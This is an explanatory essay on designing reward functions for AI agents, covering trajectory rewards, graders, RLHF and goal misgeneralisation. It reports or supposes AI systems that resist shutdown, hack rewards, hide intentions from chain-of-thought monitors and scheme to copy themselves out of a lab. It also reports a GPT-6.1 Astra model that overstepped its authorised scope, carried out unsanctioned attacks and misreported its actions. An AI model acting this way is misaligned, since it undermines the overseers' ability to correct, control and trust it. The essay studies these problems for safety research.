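An agent may also resist shutdown even when resisting uses up resources. Suppose it takes successful resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and survives. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 under Thornley's rule, against 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley answers that surviving after using very few resources to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore resist so weakly that its chance of staying on would hardly change, from 10% to 10.01% in his example. He adds that designers can make resisting less attractive to the agent, for instance by training even a patchy aversion to it. But his conclusion still depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences.

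Another difficulty is that an agent may arrange in advance to resist shutdown only after good news. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a third step earns $3 or nothing. After the toss, a neutral agent won't pay to avoid shutdown. Before the toss, though, it may build a robot that will protect it only if the toss goes well. The good outcome then makes up a larger share of the trajectories that reach the third step, which raises the agent's average total for that length from 2.5 to 3.3. Thornley thinks this is unlikely to cause serious problems, because the agent must be able to commit itself or another machine in advance, and doing so uses resources.

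POST also requires less than corrigibility does. It doesn't require an agent to repair a broken off switch, and an agent that wants paperclips might build a factory on top of the switch because that is the best site. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. An agent might also build other agents that aren't neutral, though he expects it would find copying itself easier.

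Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make AI systems perform worse. He argues that justifying this tax requires stronger evidence that catastrophic shutdown resistance is likely. The theft example shows one source of the tax. An agent that ignores how its actions affect the chance of shutdown will sometimes give up a valuable future for a small immediate gain, and its user bears the loss.

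## Training language models on whole-trajectory scores

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning already use trajectory rewards. A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token is an action, and the state is all the text so far, including the user's request. A grader typically gives the whole answer one score. When the model works as an agent, for example by running commands on a computer, the text also includes the commands and their results, and the score covers the whole run.

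Because the state contains the text so far, the main limit on per-step rewards mostly disappears. If a language model controlled the courier, the text would still include its request to the garden's owner when it reached the fork. Both its choice of route and the reward for that choice could therefore depend on whether it had asked. The limit still applies to anything that isn't in the text. When a long run produces more text than the model can process, the software around the model may delete or summarise the early part. If the owner's answer is lost, the courier reaches the fork without knowing whether it has permission.

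### One score for every action

The usual training methods belong to a family called policy gradients. They adjust the model's internal numbers in the direction that raises the expected score J fastest. That direction, the gradient ∇J, is the average over trajectories of

R(τ) × [∇log π(a₁|h₁) + ∇log π(a₂|h₂) + … + ∇log π(a_T|h_T)]

where π(a|h) is the probability that the model takes action a after history h. The derivation is short. J is the sum of P(τ)R(τ) over all trajectories, and the gradient of P(τ) is P(τ) times the gradient of log P(τ). This logarithm is a sum of two kinds of terms, one for the model's choices and one for the environment's responses. Adjusting the model doesn't change how the environment responds to a given action, so the second kind drops out.

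The reward only multiplies the sum in brackets. Developers can therefore use any trajectory reward, including one nobody knows how to split into steps. They let the model attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Most also subtract a baseline, such as the expected score for the task, so that training makes the actions in below-average attempts less likely. A fixed baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

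The courier shows what the text adds. Suppose it asks with probability x, and takes the garden with probability y if it asked and z if it didn't. Its expected score is

J = xy + (1 − x)(1 − z)

If all three probabilities start at ½, a small increase in y raises J, and so does a small decrease in z, but a small change in x doesn't affect J. So training first teaches the courier to match its route to its request. A courier that can't remember whether it asked has to use the same probability for y and z. The gradient at the starting point is then zero, so training gives it no direction.

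A single score doesn't show which actions earned it. This credit assignment problem gets worse as runs get longer. Suppose an agent makes a series of independent choices, each right half the time, and its score is the number of right choices. Getting the first choice right raises the average score by 1, but random variation in the other choices obscures this effect. With 10 other choices, that variation has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and it takes about 40 runs for the effect to be twice its standard error. With 1,000 other choices, it takes about 4,000 runs.

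Policy gradients reinforce the bad actions in a successful run along with the good ones. If the courier bumps into a fence but still delivers correctly, training makes bumping into fences slightly more likely. This averages out over many runs, as long as runs that avoid the fence score at least as well. If the bad action raises the score, more runs don't help, because the algorithm has assigned credit correctly and the score itself is wrong.

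Earlier feedback would reduce the number of runs needed. A designer who can estimate the final score of an unfinished run can use changes in that estimate as rewards during the run, which leaves the undiscounted total the same. But estimating the score of a half-finished computer program or legal argument may be as hard as grading the finished one.

### Four kinds of grader

The formula works with any score, so what a model learns depends on what the grader can express and what information the grader has.

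| Grader | How it produces a score | What it can express | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome checker | a program tests the result | any property of the result that a program can test | how the agent got the result |
| Process reward | a person or model scores each step | good conduct at each step | links between distant steps, unless it also has the earlier text |
| Learned reward model | a network trained on human judgements scores the text | in principle, any function of the text | differences that its features merge or its judges overlook |
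| Language model with a rubric | a language model applies written criteria | anything the designer can describe in words | anything missing from the transcript or open to misreading |

An outcome checker is close to a final-state reward, so it gives the courier's four deliveries the same score. It suits mathematics problems with known answers and code with good tests, because it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. The courier's designer could have the program search the robot's log for a request, but the program would then be checking the trajectory as well as the outcome.

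Process rewards make credit assignment easier because the feedback arrives near the action. But if the grader scores the step at the fork without knowing what happened before, no choice of the four numbers works, just as with any other per-step reward. Adding up the scores can also reward length. A mathematical proof with twelve valid steps would score higher than one with five, so a model would learn to pad its proofs. The designer can instead score the proof by its weakest step, but then the reward is no longer a sum over steps.

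A learned reward model or a language model with a rubric can score the whole transcript. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes such graders at OpenAI as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward. The rubric for the courier can be one English sentence. The grader doesn't have to be able to do the task, but it must recognise a request, a refusal and a garden in the transcript. It also reads text that the agent wrote. If the courier writes "the owner has agreed" and the transcript doesn't include the owner's reply, the grader has to decide whether to believe the courier.

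### What people compare when they compare trajectories

Learned reward models usually get their data from people who see two trajectories and choose the better one, since most people find this easier than giving a number. This form of reward modelling is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it requires a model of how people choose. The usual one assumes that the judge gives each trajectory a score S and prefers A to B with probability

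P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[S(A) − S(B)]))

where α sets how reliably the judge picks the higher score. With α = 1, a gap of 1 means that judges choose the better trajectory 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means that they do so 95% of the time.

These gaps come from how consistently people choose, whereas those in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem come from the risks a person would accept. Suppose 95% of judges prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, but only 73% prefer an answer with the right dose of a medicine to one that recommends slightly too much, because the others miss the error. The fitted reward penalises the spelling mistake three times as much as the wrong dose. It ranks each pair correctly, but a model that maximises the average reward would accept a wrong dose to avoid a spelling mistake.

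The formula also leaves open what the judge's score measures. When people compare two complete answers to one question, they can judge what is in front of them. When they compare short segments of a longer run, they may also think about what happens next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three possible scores:

- The *partial return* adds up the rewards within the segment. It has been the standard assumption since a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others popularised it.
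- The *cumulative advantage* adds up, for each action, its value minus the value of the best action available. The value includes future rewards. With the sign reversed, this is the *regret* model of Brad Knox and others.
- The *bootstrapped return* is the partial return plus V(s_T), the judge's estimate of the reward still to come from the segment's last state.

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. One segment moves one step left, to the edge of the grid, and the other moves two steps right, towards the treasure. Suppose reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10, each step gives a reward of −1, and the treasure is three steps from the end of the second segment. From the left edge, the treasure is six steps away, or two if the grid wraps around so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

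| Score | One step left | Two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, judge thinks the edge is a dead end | 3 | 5 |
| Bootstrapped return, judge thinks the grid wraps around | 7 | 5 |

The partial return ranks the step left higher whatever the judge believes, because that segment is shorter. Cumulative advantage gives the same ranking as bootstrapped return here. This is because both segments start in the same state and, without discounting or chance, the advantages in a segment add up to its bootstrapped return minus the value of its first state.

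The two models differ in what a learner infers from the choice. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the grid wraps around and picks the step left. Under the regret model, a learner that knows the grid doesn't wrap, and assumes that judges know this too, can explain the choice only by a large reward somewhere on the left. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return fits the rewards and the judge's expectations separately, so it can conclude that the judge wants the treasure and expects to reach it by going left. For the same reason, a learner watching someone choose between chess positions should infer that she wants to win, not that she values capturing queens.

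Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. First, some per-step reward represents the judge's preferences over lotteries of infinite trajectories. Second, she compares segments by imagining how each would continue under one fixed policy and one fixed model of the environment. Under that policy and model, the starting state must have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. Then some pair (r, V) explains all her choices between segments, and in every such pair, r represents what she ultimately wants, even if her beliefs are false. The first assumption excludes the courier's designer, unless the state includes whether the robot has permission.

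### Judges who imagine a clumsy agent

The regret model assumes that the agent behaves perfectly after the segment ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may imagine a less capable agent. It replaces the best policy in the regret model with π_belief, the policy the judge thinks the agent will follow. Overestimating the agent can be dangerous. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. A judge who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, but a car trained on her choices may go over the edge if it drives slightly worse than she imagined.

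In their theory, the ideal belief is the one that leads to the best trained policy, given a fixed set of pairs to compare. They prove that if a judge's estimate of an action's value is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. With γ = 0.9, an error of half a point can reduce expected return by up to 5 points. The proof covers comparisons of single steps by a judge whose choices always follow their estimates, and an agent that learns a separate action for each state.

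To test the idea with more limited agents, they simulated judges on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent acted at random with a fixed probability that training couldn't reduce, and the judge assumed some such probability, which could be wrong. Each entry in the table is the average return after training:

| Noise the judge assumes | Real noise 0 | Real noise 0.1 | Real noise 0.3 | Real noise 0.5 |
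|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate judge produced the best agent in three of the four columns. The exception was at a real noise level of 0.1, where a judge who expected perfect behaviour produced a clearly better agent than one who knew the noise level. At 0.3, the accurate judge's advantage was small, and the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. The results support the claim that assuming a perfect agent can be harmful when the agent is clumsy, but they don't show that more accurate beliefs always help.

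Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's beliefs affect their choices. Participants compared 15 pairs of driving-simulator videos. All the driving was legal, but one car in each pair drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers balanced the groups at 46 each. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen neither video.

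This is modest evidence that the same person's choices may change with what she thinks the agent can do. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour before they choose. A sample that hid the agent's failures would manipulate their judgements instead of correcting them. Similarly, deleting and rebuilding a database may be a coding agent's quickest repair, but a judge should prefer it only if the agent can be relied on to make a backup first.

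### When judges disagree

A reward model usually combines choices from many people. Suppose three judges each rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No reward can match these majority preferences, because A would need a higher score than itself. A richer record of the trajectory doesn't help, since the problem comes from turning several people's preferences into one number.

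Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles interact with the design of the reward model. A common design first describes each answer by a list of numerical features and then computes the score from those features. Two answers with the same features must get the same score. Dong and colleagues measure how much worse the reward model predicts people's choices than a forecaster who knows the true percentages, and they prove that this excess loss splits into two parts:

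excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss arises when the model treats different answers as the same. The agreement cost arises when no single score fits the choices among answers the model can tell apart.

They illustrate this with three answers in a cycle like the one above, where each answer beats the next two thirds of the time. Two yes-or-no features together distinguish all three answers, but the first feature alone doesn't distinguish answer 1 from answer 3. With only that feature, answers 1 and 3 are merged, and the merged answer beats answer 2 half the time on average, because answer 1 beats answer 2 two thirds of the time and answer 3 beats it one third of the time. Giving every answer the same score fits this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and all the loss is embedding loss. With both features, the embedding loss is zero, but the scores now have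 to fit the full cycle. The best reward still gives every answer the same score, so all the loss is agreement cost. The total loss, averaged over randomly drawn pairs, is 0.038 in both cases.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound for rewards whose predictions aren't too extreme:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²C

Here e is the mean squared error that merging answers causes in the percentages, and C is a weighted probability that three random answers form a cycle in which each beats the next by at least δ. ℓ is log[(1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)], so cycles with larger margins count for more. In the example with both features, the bound guarantees a loss of at least 0.012. Adding features can't increase e or lower a guaranteed minimum for C.

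In experiments with synthetic judges, joke ratings, sushi rankings and people's choices between chatbot answers, descriptions with more features lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Dong and colleagues conclude that the best number depends on the dataset, and that training the features and the reward together doesn't reliably find that number. They also found the same tradeoff in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

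If the score can be any function of the features, adding a feature can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons, because the score doesn't have to depend on the new one. The tradeoff's minimum at an intermediate number of features must therefore come from how the researchers fitted the reward or what restrictions they placed on it. The decomposition does show that better features can't remove the disagreement between judges. Developers could fit a separate reward for each judge in the example, because each has a consistent ranking, but they would still have to decide which judge the language model should follow.

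### Scores that depend on what the grader sees

The agent trains on the grader's score, even if the designer knows exactly which trajectory reward she wants. The grader gets some view of the trajectory, such as the final files or the visible part of the transcript, and two runs that look the same in that view must get the same expected score. A trajectory reward can therefore express a value that the grader can't measure in training.

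*Reward hacking*, a form of specification gaming, means exploiting the grader's mistakes to get a high score. Even a small error rate can lead to many hacks. Suppose that before training, a model solves a hard task honestly in 2% of its attempts and fools the grader in 1%, so one third of the rewarded attempts are hacks. If training raises the frequency of all rewarded attempts by the same factor until the model produces nothing else, the measured success rate is 100%, but one third of those successes are still hacks. On a harder task that the model solves honestly only 0.1% of the time, 91% of the final successes would be hacks, even if the model still fooled the grader in only 1% of attempts before training.

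Capable language models do this in practice. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) looked for reward hacking by reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act or answer. A weaker model, GPT-4o, read a stronger model's chain of thought while the stronger model worked on coding tasks. This caught hacks far more effectively than looking only at the stronger model's actions and outputs. The monitor can also be used as a grader, so that the model is penalised for the hacks the monitor finds. With light training, this made agents both more capable and better aligned.

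OpenAI nevertheless tries to keep the chain of thought away from its graders. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that if the reward depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to write misleading reasoning, which would be less useful for detecting bad behaviour during and after training. Graders accidentally saw some chains of thought during the training of recent models. OpenAI examined whether this had damaged its ability to monitor those models, and a reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis.

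In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, checking the training tasks for flaws, penalising models that try to exploit the test environment, and storing transcripts where nobody can alter them.

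Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader makes some values harder to train. If one model leaves a test file alone because it didn't notice the file, and another does so because it decided not to cheat, a grader that sees only their actions must give them the same score. Developers accept this because a monitor that doesn't affect the reward can still read the reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Penalizing a model for writing down that intention could teach it to leave the intention out and still cheat.

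### Staying within the authorised scope

Whether an agent stayed within its user's limits depends on how it acted, which the final result may not show. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation," as Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could carry on with a task without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when this might be unsafe. It had also become less prone to stopping before a task was finished, a habit OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said that it remains difficult to balance finishing tasks with staying within scope.

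The courier's designer faces a similar balance, since she wants the robot to ask when it needs permission and not otherwise. For a software agent, her scores might look like this:

| Run | Outcome checker | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|
| finishes the task within its scope | 1 | 1 |
| asks one needless question, then finishes within its scope | 1 | 0.9 |
| stops early, although it could have finished within its scope | 0 | 0 |
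| finishes by using an account it had no permission to use | 1 | −1 |

The outcome checker penalises stopping early but not breaking into an account. If the agent sometimes can't finish without the account, training on the checker's score rewards breaking in. This could produce what OpenAI found, a more persistent model that oversteps its limits more often, but nobody has shown that it did. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company still plans to look for the root cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour.

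To score a trajectory, the designer needs a record of what the user authorised, what the agent did and which permissions it received along the way. The agent's own summary isn't enough, because GPT-6.1 Astra was also less reliable than its predecessor at reporting what it had done. A log that the agent can't change would show that the agent used an account, but the grader would still have to work out whether a request such as "fix the website" authorised using it.

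The UK's AI Security Institute measured such behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports rates of 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on fewer tasks. In some tests, Astra attacked simulated targets even when its instructions explicitly said that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. We therefore can't infer from these rates how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

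Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope and then took it anyway, for example because it thought the action was harmless. A grader couldn't tell this from a misunderstanding of the instructions by looking only at Astra's commands. A grader that follows OpenAI's guidelines can penalise both breaches, but it can't use the reasoning to penalise the deliberate one more heavily.

It also matters how reliably the grader detects breaches. Suppose an agent is unsure whether it may use an account. If it asks, it always stays within its scope and scores 0.9, after losing 0.1 points for asking. If it doesn't ask, it scores 1 when the account is within its scope and −1 when it isn't. Asking then gives a higher expected score when the chance of a breach is above 5%. If the grader misses half of all breaches and gives those runs a score of 1, that threshold rises to 10%. The designer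 can restore the 5% threshold by doubling the gap between the scores for a clean run and a detected breach, from 2 points to 4, but only if she knows what fraction of breaches the grader misses.

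## From the reward function to the agent's values

Suppose the courier's designer has written a trajectory reward that expresses exactly what she wants, and the grader measures it without error. The robot may still not share her values, because training uses the reward function only to score the trajectories the robot produces, and many other reward functions would give those trajectories the same scores.

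### Reward functions that agree in training

Suppose the courier trains in a town where every garden has a gate. It ends up asking whenever it is about to cross a garden and at no other time, so it scores 1 on every trip. It could have learned either of two rules:

| Situation | "Ask before crossing a garden" | "Ask before going through a gate" | Occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| garden with a gate | asks | asks | yes |
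| open road | doesn't ask | doesn't ask | yes |
| garden without a gate | asks | crosses without asking | no |
| car park with a gate | doesn't ask | asks | no |

Both rules earn full reward until the courier meets a garden without a gate. A courier that learned the second rule then walks straight across, still able to find the shortest way and keep out of the pond. This is an example of goal misgeneralization. The reward function is correct in both towns, unlike the per-step rewards that work in one environment and fail in another.

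The designer's reward function has the same effect on the agent as any other that agrees with it in training. Let R be her reward function, and let R′ be one that gives the same score to every trajectory in the training run but rewards crossing ungated gardens unasked. Suppose one run uses R and another uses R′, with the same initial network and random numbers. The first batch of trajectories is the same in both runs and gets the same scores, so the algorithm makes the same update. The second batch is then also the same, and so on to the end. Both runs therefore produce the same agent, so whatever R expresses about ungated gardens has no influence on it.

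Training covers only a tiny share of the trajectories that a trajectory reward can distinguish. In the earlier 20-step task with about 10³² possible trajectories, a billion training episodes cover at most about one in 10²³. The agent's behaviour on the other trajectories depends on how it generalises, which in turn depends on its initial network, the learning algorithm and the examples it happened to see. The agent also needs to generalise to be useful, because the courier, for example, has to navigate streets it did not see in training.

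The designer can separate these two rules by adding ungated gardens to the training, but this doesn't separate them from other rules, such as "ask when somebody might be at home". She can only test for differences that she thinks of or that turn up by chance, and rare cases may not turn up. If one garden in a thousand has no gate, a courier that trains on 500 gardens has a 61% chance of never seeing one.

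*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) raises the same worry on a larger scale. It argues that if developers train very capable AI systems like today's best models, the systems could learn goals that conflict with human interests and carry over to situations beyond their training.

Steven Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he describes the brain as a reinforcement learner whose reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. When we consider a plan, we use a learned estimate of how good it is rather than the reward function itself, and the reward comes only after we act. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because their learned estimate for taking it is low, even though their reward function would score it very highly. Some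 alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their reward function to match their values.

We approve of this because we are the agents. A designer should find it less reassuring, since an AI system might, for the same reason, edit the reward function she wrote. If the agent keeps learning after training, the reward function can correct a bad plan after the agent has carried it out. That is soon enough if the agent trampled a flower bed, but too late if it copied itself to another computer or changed the reward function.

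### Whether agents come to want reward

The goal of getting as much reward as possible fits the scores in every training run. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents are unlikely to learn this as their main goal. He uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing its task than complete its task without getting reward.

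Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the learning algorithm strengthen whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Turner asks why the robot would want to press the button itself if it later worked out what the button does. Training has strengthened its habits of dealing with rubbish, not an interest in the button. The robot can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep doing so instead of picking up rubbish.

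The policy-gradient formula fits this description. R(τ) multiplies the update, but the policy doesn't need it as an input, so the courier may never observe the reward of 1 it gets for a correct delivery. Turner concludes that we should think of a reward function as a reinforcement schedule, not as a statement of how good different outcomes are. He wants researchers to ask how training can produce good patterns of thought instead of looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise.

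He had expected some readers to cite theorems showing that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward. These theorems typically assume that the agent explores everything. If they applied to people, he says, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to get it. Real agents don't explore that way, because an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

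Turner argues that even if training selects agents for high reward, they need not aim for reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and most humans don't aim to do that. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects, which is the same ambiguity as with the gates.

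Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He expects an agent that understands its situation well to score higher if it chooses actions because they lead to reward than if it just tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. The two would score equally only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden applied the same point to human feedback, arguing that an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

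The disagreement depends on whether reward-seeking reasoning occurs at the start of training and whether the grader's mistakes give it an advantage. Suppose the courier's grader makes mistakes on 2% of trips, so a courier that predicts those mistakes scores slightly higher than one that only follows the designer's rule. Suppose also that this advantage multiplies the odds of reward-seeking reasoning by 1.02 in every round of training. If the odds start at one in a million, they become even after about 700 rounds. If they start at zero, they stay at zero, and with a perfect grader there is no advantage to increase them.

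Byrnes answered Christiano that small advantages don't always win. In the first examples an agent meets, completing the task and getting reward usually go together, so the agent might come to want either or both. Regularisation, which penalises some policies to keep learning stable or simple, can also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Richard Ngo thought that agents could learn other goals before training settled on reward, but that Turner had stated his case far too strongly. Chris van Merwijk said that the basic point was already in a paper he had co-written, which distinguishes the objective used in training from the one a trained model pursues.

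Turner has narrowed his claim several times. In November 2022, he withdrew the statement that reward only reinforces thoughts the agent already has, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023, he limited the essay to model-free policy gradients, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a learned model of the world. By 2025, he had accepted that language models might think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, because they have already been trained on so much text, and that human feedback might well reinforce such thoughts. He now says the question is empirical.

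He still makes the broader argument. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he writes that he spent thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems because he believed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. He now regards that effort as misdirected.

Later work has made it more plausible that agents might seek reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this a natural hypothesis, because reward is a simple goal and an agent that wants it needs no extra reasoning to see why it should score well. The same two features make some related goals plausible too. *Physics of RL* (2026) proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Turner's original essay gave a possible reason, which is that each task-specific habit helps only on its own task, while thinking about reward can help on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets. In the mathematical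 model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. But this is a toy model, and it doesn't show how varied a real system's training would have to be.

Turner's claim about the nature of reward functions holds up better than his prediction about what agents will want. Even an agent that seeks reward does so because training shaped it that way, not because the reward function describes what to want. A courier that seeks reward doesn't share its designer's values either, because it asks for permission only as long as asking earns points.

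### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes introduces the term *behaviorist* for a reward that depends only on an agent's outward actions and the state of the world. He says that the term covers almost every reward function in the literature, from game scores to reward models trained on human judgements. A trajectory reward is also behaviorist if the trajectory records only what the agent observed and did, in which case it scores the agent's conduct and not its motives, as the rewards for virtues do.

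He argues that punishing an agent for lying and stealing looks the same, in training, as punishing it for getting caught. Suppose one courier asks before crossing a garden because it belongs to someone else, and another asks only where it thinks a camera can see it. Asking costs 0.1 points, cameras cover 90% of the gardens, and the grader counts unseen crossings as acceptable. The first courier averages 0.9 per garden. The second gets 0.9 in gardens with cameras and 1 in the others, an average of 0.91, so training favours it. With a perfect grader, the two would score the same in training and behave differently only when the second found a garden where nobody could check.

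Byrnes expects such training to produce AI systems that scheme, acting cooperative while looking for chances to escape control. In his main example, an AI in a laboratory would like to put a copy of itself on the internet, where the copy could gather money and power, which would help with almost any aim that training might have given the AI. If it wanted to write a great scientific paper, for example, its copy could run experiments and hire ghostwriters. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because training often misses strategies that would earn more reward.

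Most of the essay answers objections, including the suggestion that developers could set traps by staging opportunities to break the rules and punishing the AI if it takes them. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the guards dead, the front door open and a bus waiting outside, the prisoner won't stay in his cell. The punishments taught him which attempts fail, but he still wants to be free. Byrnes recommends traps for checking whether an AI is safe, but not for giving it good motives.

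Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so an agent should learn the simpler version. Byrnes replies that existing programs easily learn exceptions that affect their reward, for example that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

He is less confident about present-day language models. In 2025 he wrote that their abilities came mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text, and that pretraining gave them many human habits, including good ones. He expected more reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes to gradually weaken that influence, and noted that models trained this way had often lied and cheated. His argument is mainly about future agents that learn and plan more like the human brain.

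A critic in the comments argued that scheming was possible but not inevitable. Training rewards an agent for what happens within a limited time, the critic said, so secretly gathering power is worth it only if it pays off within that time, which is currently short. Byrnes answered that an agent with foresight isn't limited in this way, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan.

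The same critic defended using AI assistants as graders, arguing that they only need to catch enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Developers could start with trustworthy humans and use each trustworthy generation of AI to help oversee the next. The critic also accused Byrnes of assuming a perfect schemer and flawed overseers. In response, Byrnes toned down one part of his argument but kept his main conclusion. He compared the AI to a child who enjoys climbing hills and comes to want to go to outer space. It is easy to keep the child out of a rocket, but very hard to stop him from ever enjoying being high up.

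Both points seem right to me. Good overseers may stop an agent from acting on a bad motive for as long as they can keep up with the agent, but that doesn't show that the motive is absent. A developer who relies on oversight therefore needs to know how long overseers can keep up.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. He believes human social instincts work this way. In *Reward Function Design*, he suggests people get a small reward just from imagining that someone they admire approves of them, even when alone. Most of us wouldn't destroy a planet of happy aliens for a cup of bubble tea, even if we knew nobody would ever find out.

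Byrnes explains the mechanism with a spider. Suppose a person gets a negative reward when she sees a large spider, and she closes her eyes. If the reward depends only on what she sees, she soon learns that closing her eyes stops it. But if the reward system also responds to the thought that a spider is nearby, she keeps getting a negative reward until the spider is gone. Byrnes calls this generalisation *upstream* of the reward, because the reward itself extends to the new situation before she learns from it. A courier with a similar reward would lose points for planning to cross a garden unasked, whether or not a camera could see it.

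To build this, the designer would need a way to read the robot's internal states, and the robot might learn to defeat it. A reader pointed out that Byrnes's argument against behaviorist rewards seems to apply here too. A detector for sincere motives can make mistakes, and training would then favour an agent that produces the signs of sincerity without the motive. OpenAI keeps its models' written reasoning away from graders because of a similar worry. Byrnes partly agreed. He thinks curiosity rewards, for instance, make alignment harder, although they depend on an agent's internal state. He claims only that some rewards that depend on internal states might avoid the problem, as those in the human brain seem to.

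Byrnes also considers stopping changes to the agent's motives before they fit the reward function too closely. A courier that has learned "ask before crossing" might then stop learning before it discovers where the cameras are. But if training stops too early, the courier may keep a crude rule such as "ask at gates". Byrnes thinks that stopping all such learning after a fixed time is too blunt, and that more selective methods also have problems. He says he doesn't have a full solution.

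### Correcting the reward function by trial and error

The reward function may not need to be right the first time. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest that AI systems could keep improving it as they learn. They expect future agents to learn mainly from acting in the world over months or years. If people only judge whether an action looks good, an agent can't discover strategies that they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore prefer rewards based on measured consequences. A fitness assistant might use a person's heart rate, sleep and number of steps, and a Spanish tutor might use her exam results.

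A neural network would choose and combine these measurements according to what the user wants, and the user's feedback would then adjust the network. The paper calls this two-level optimisation, with the user's satisfaction on top and the measurements below. If an agent started making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. The paper compares this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when somebody exploits them, and acknowledges that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

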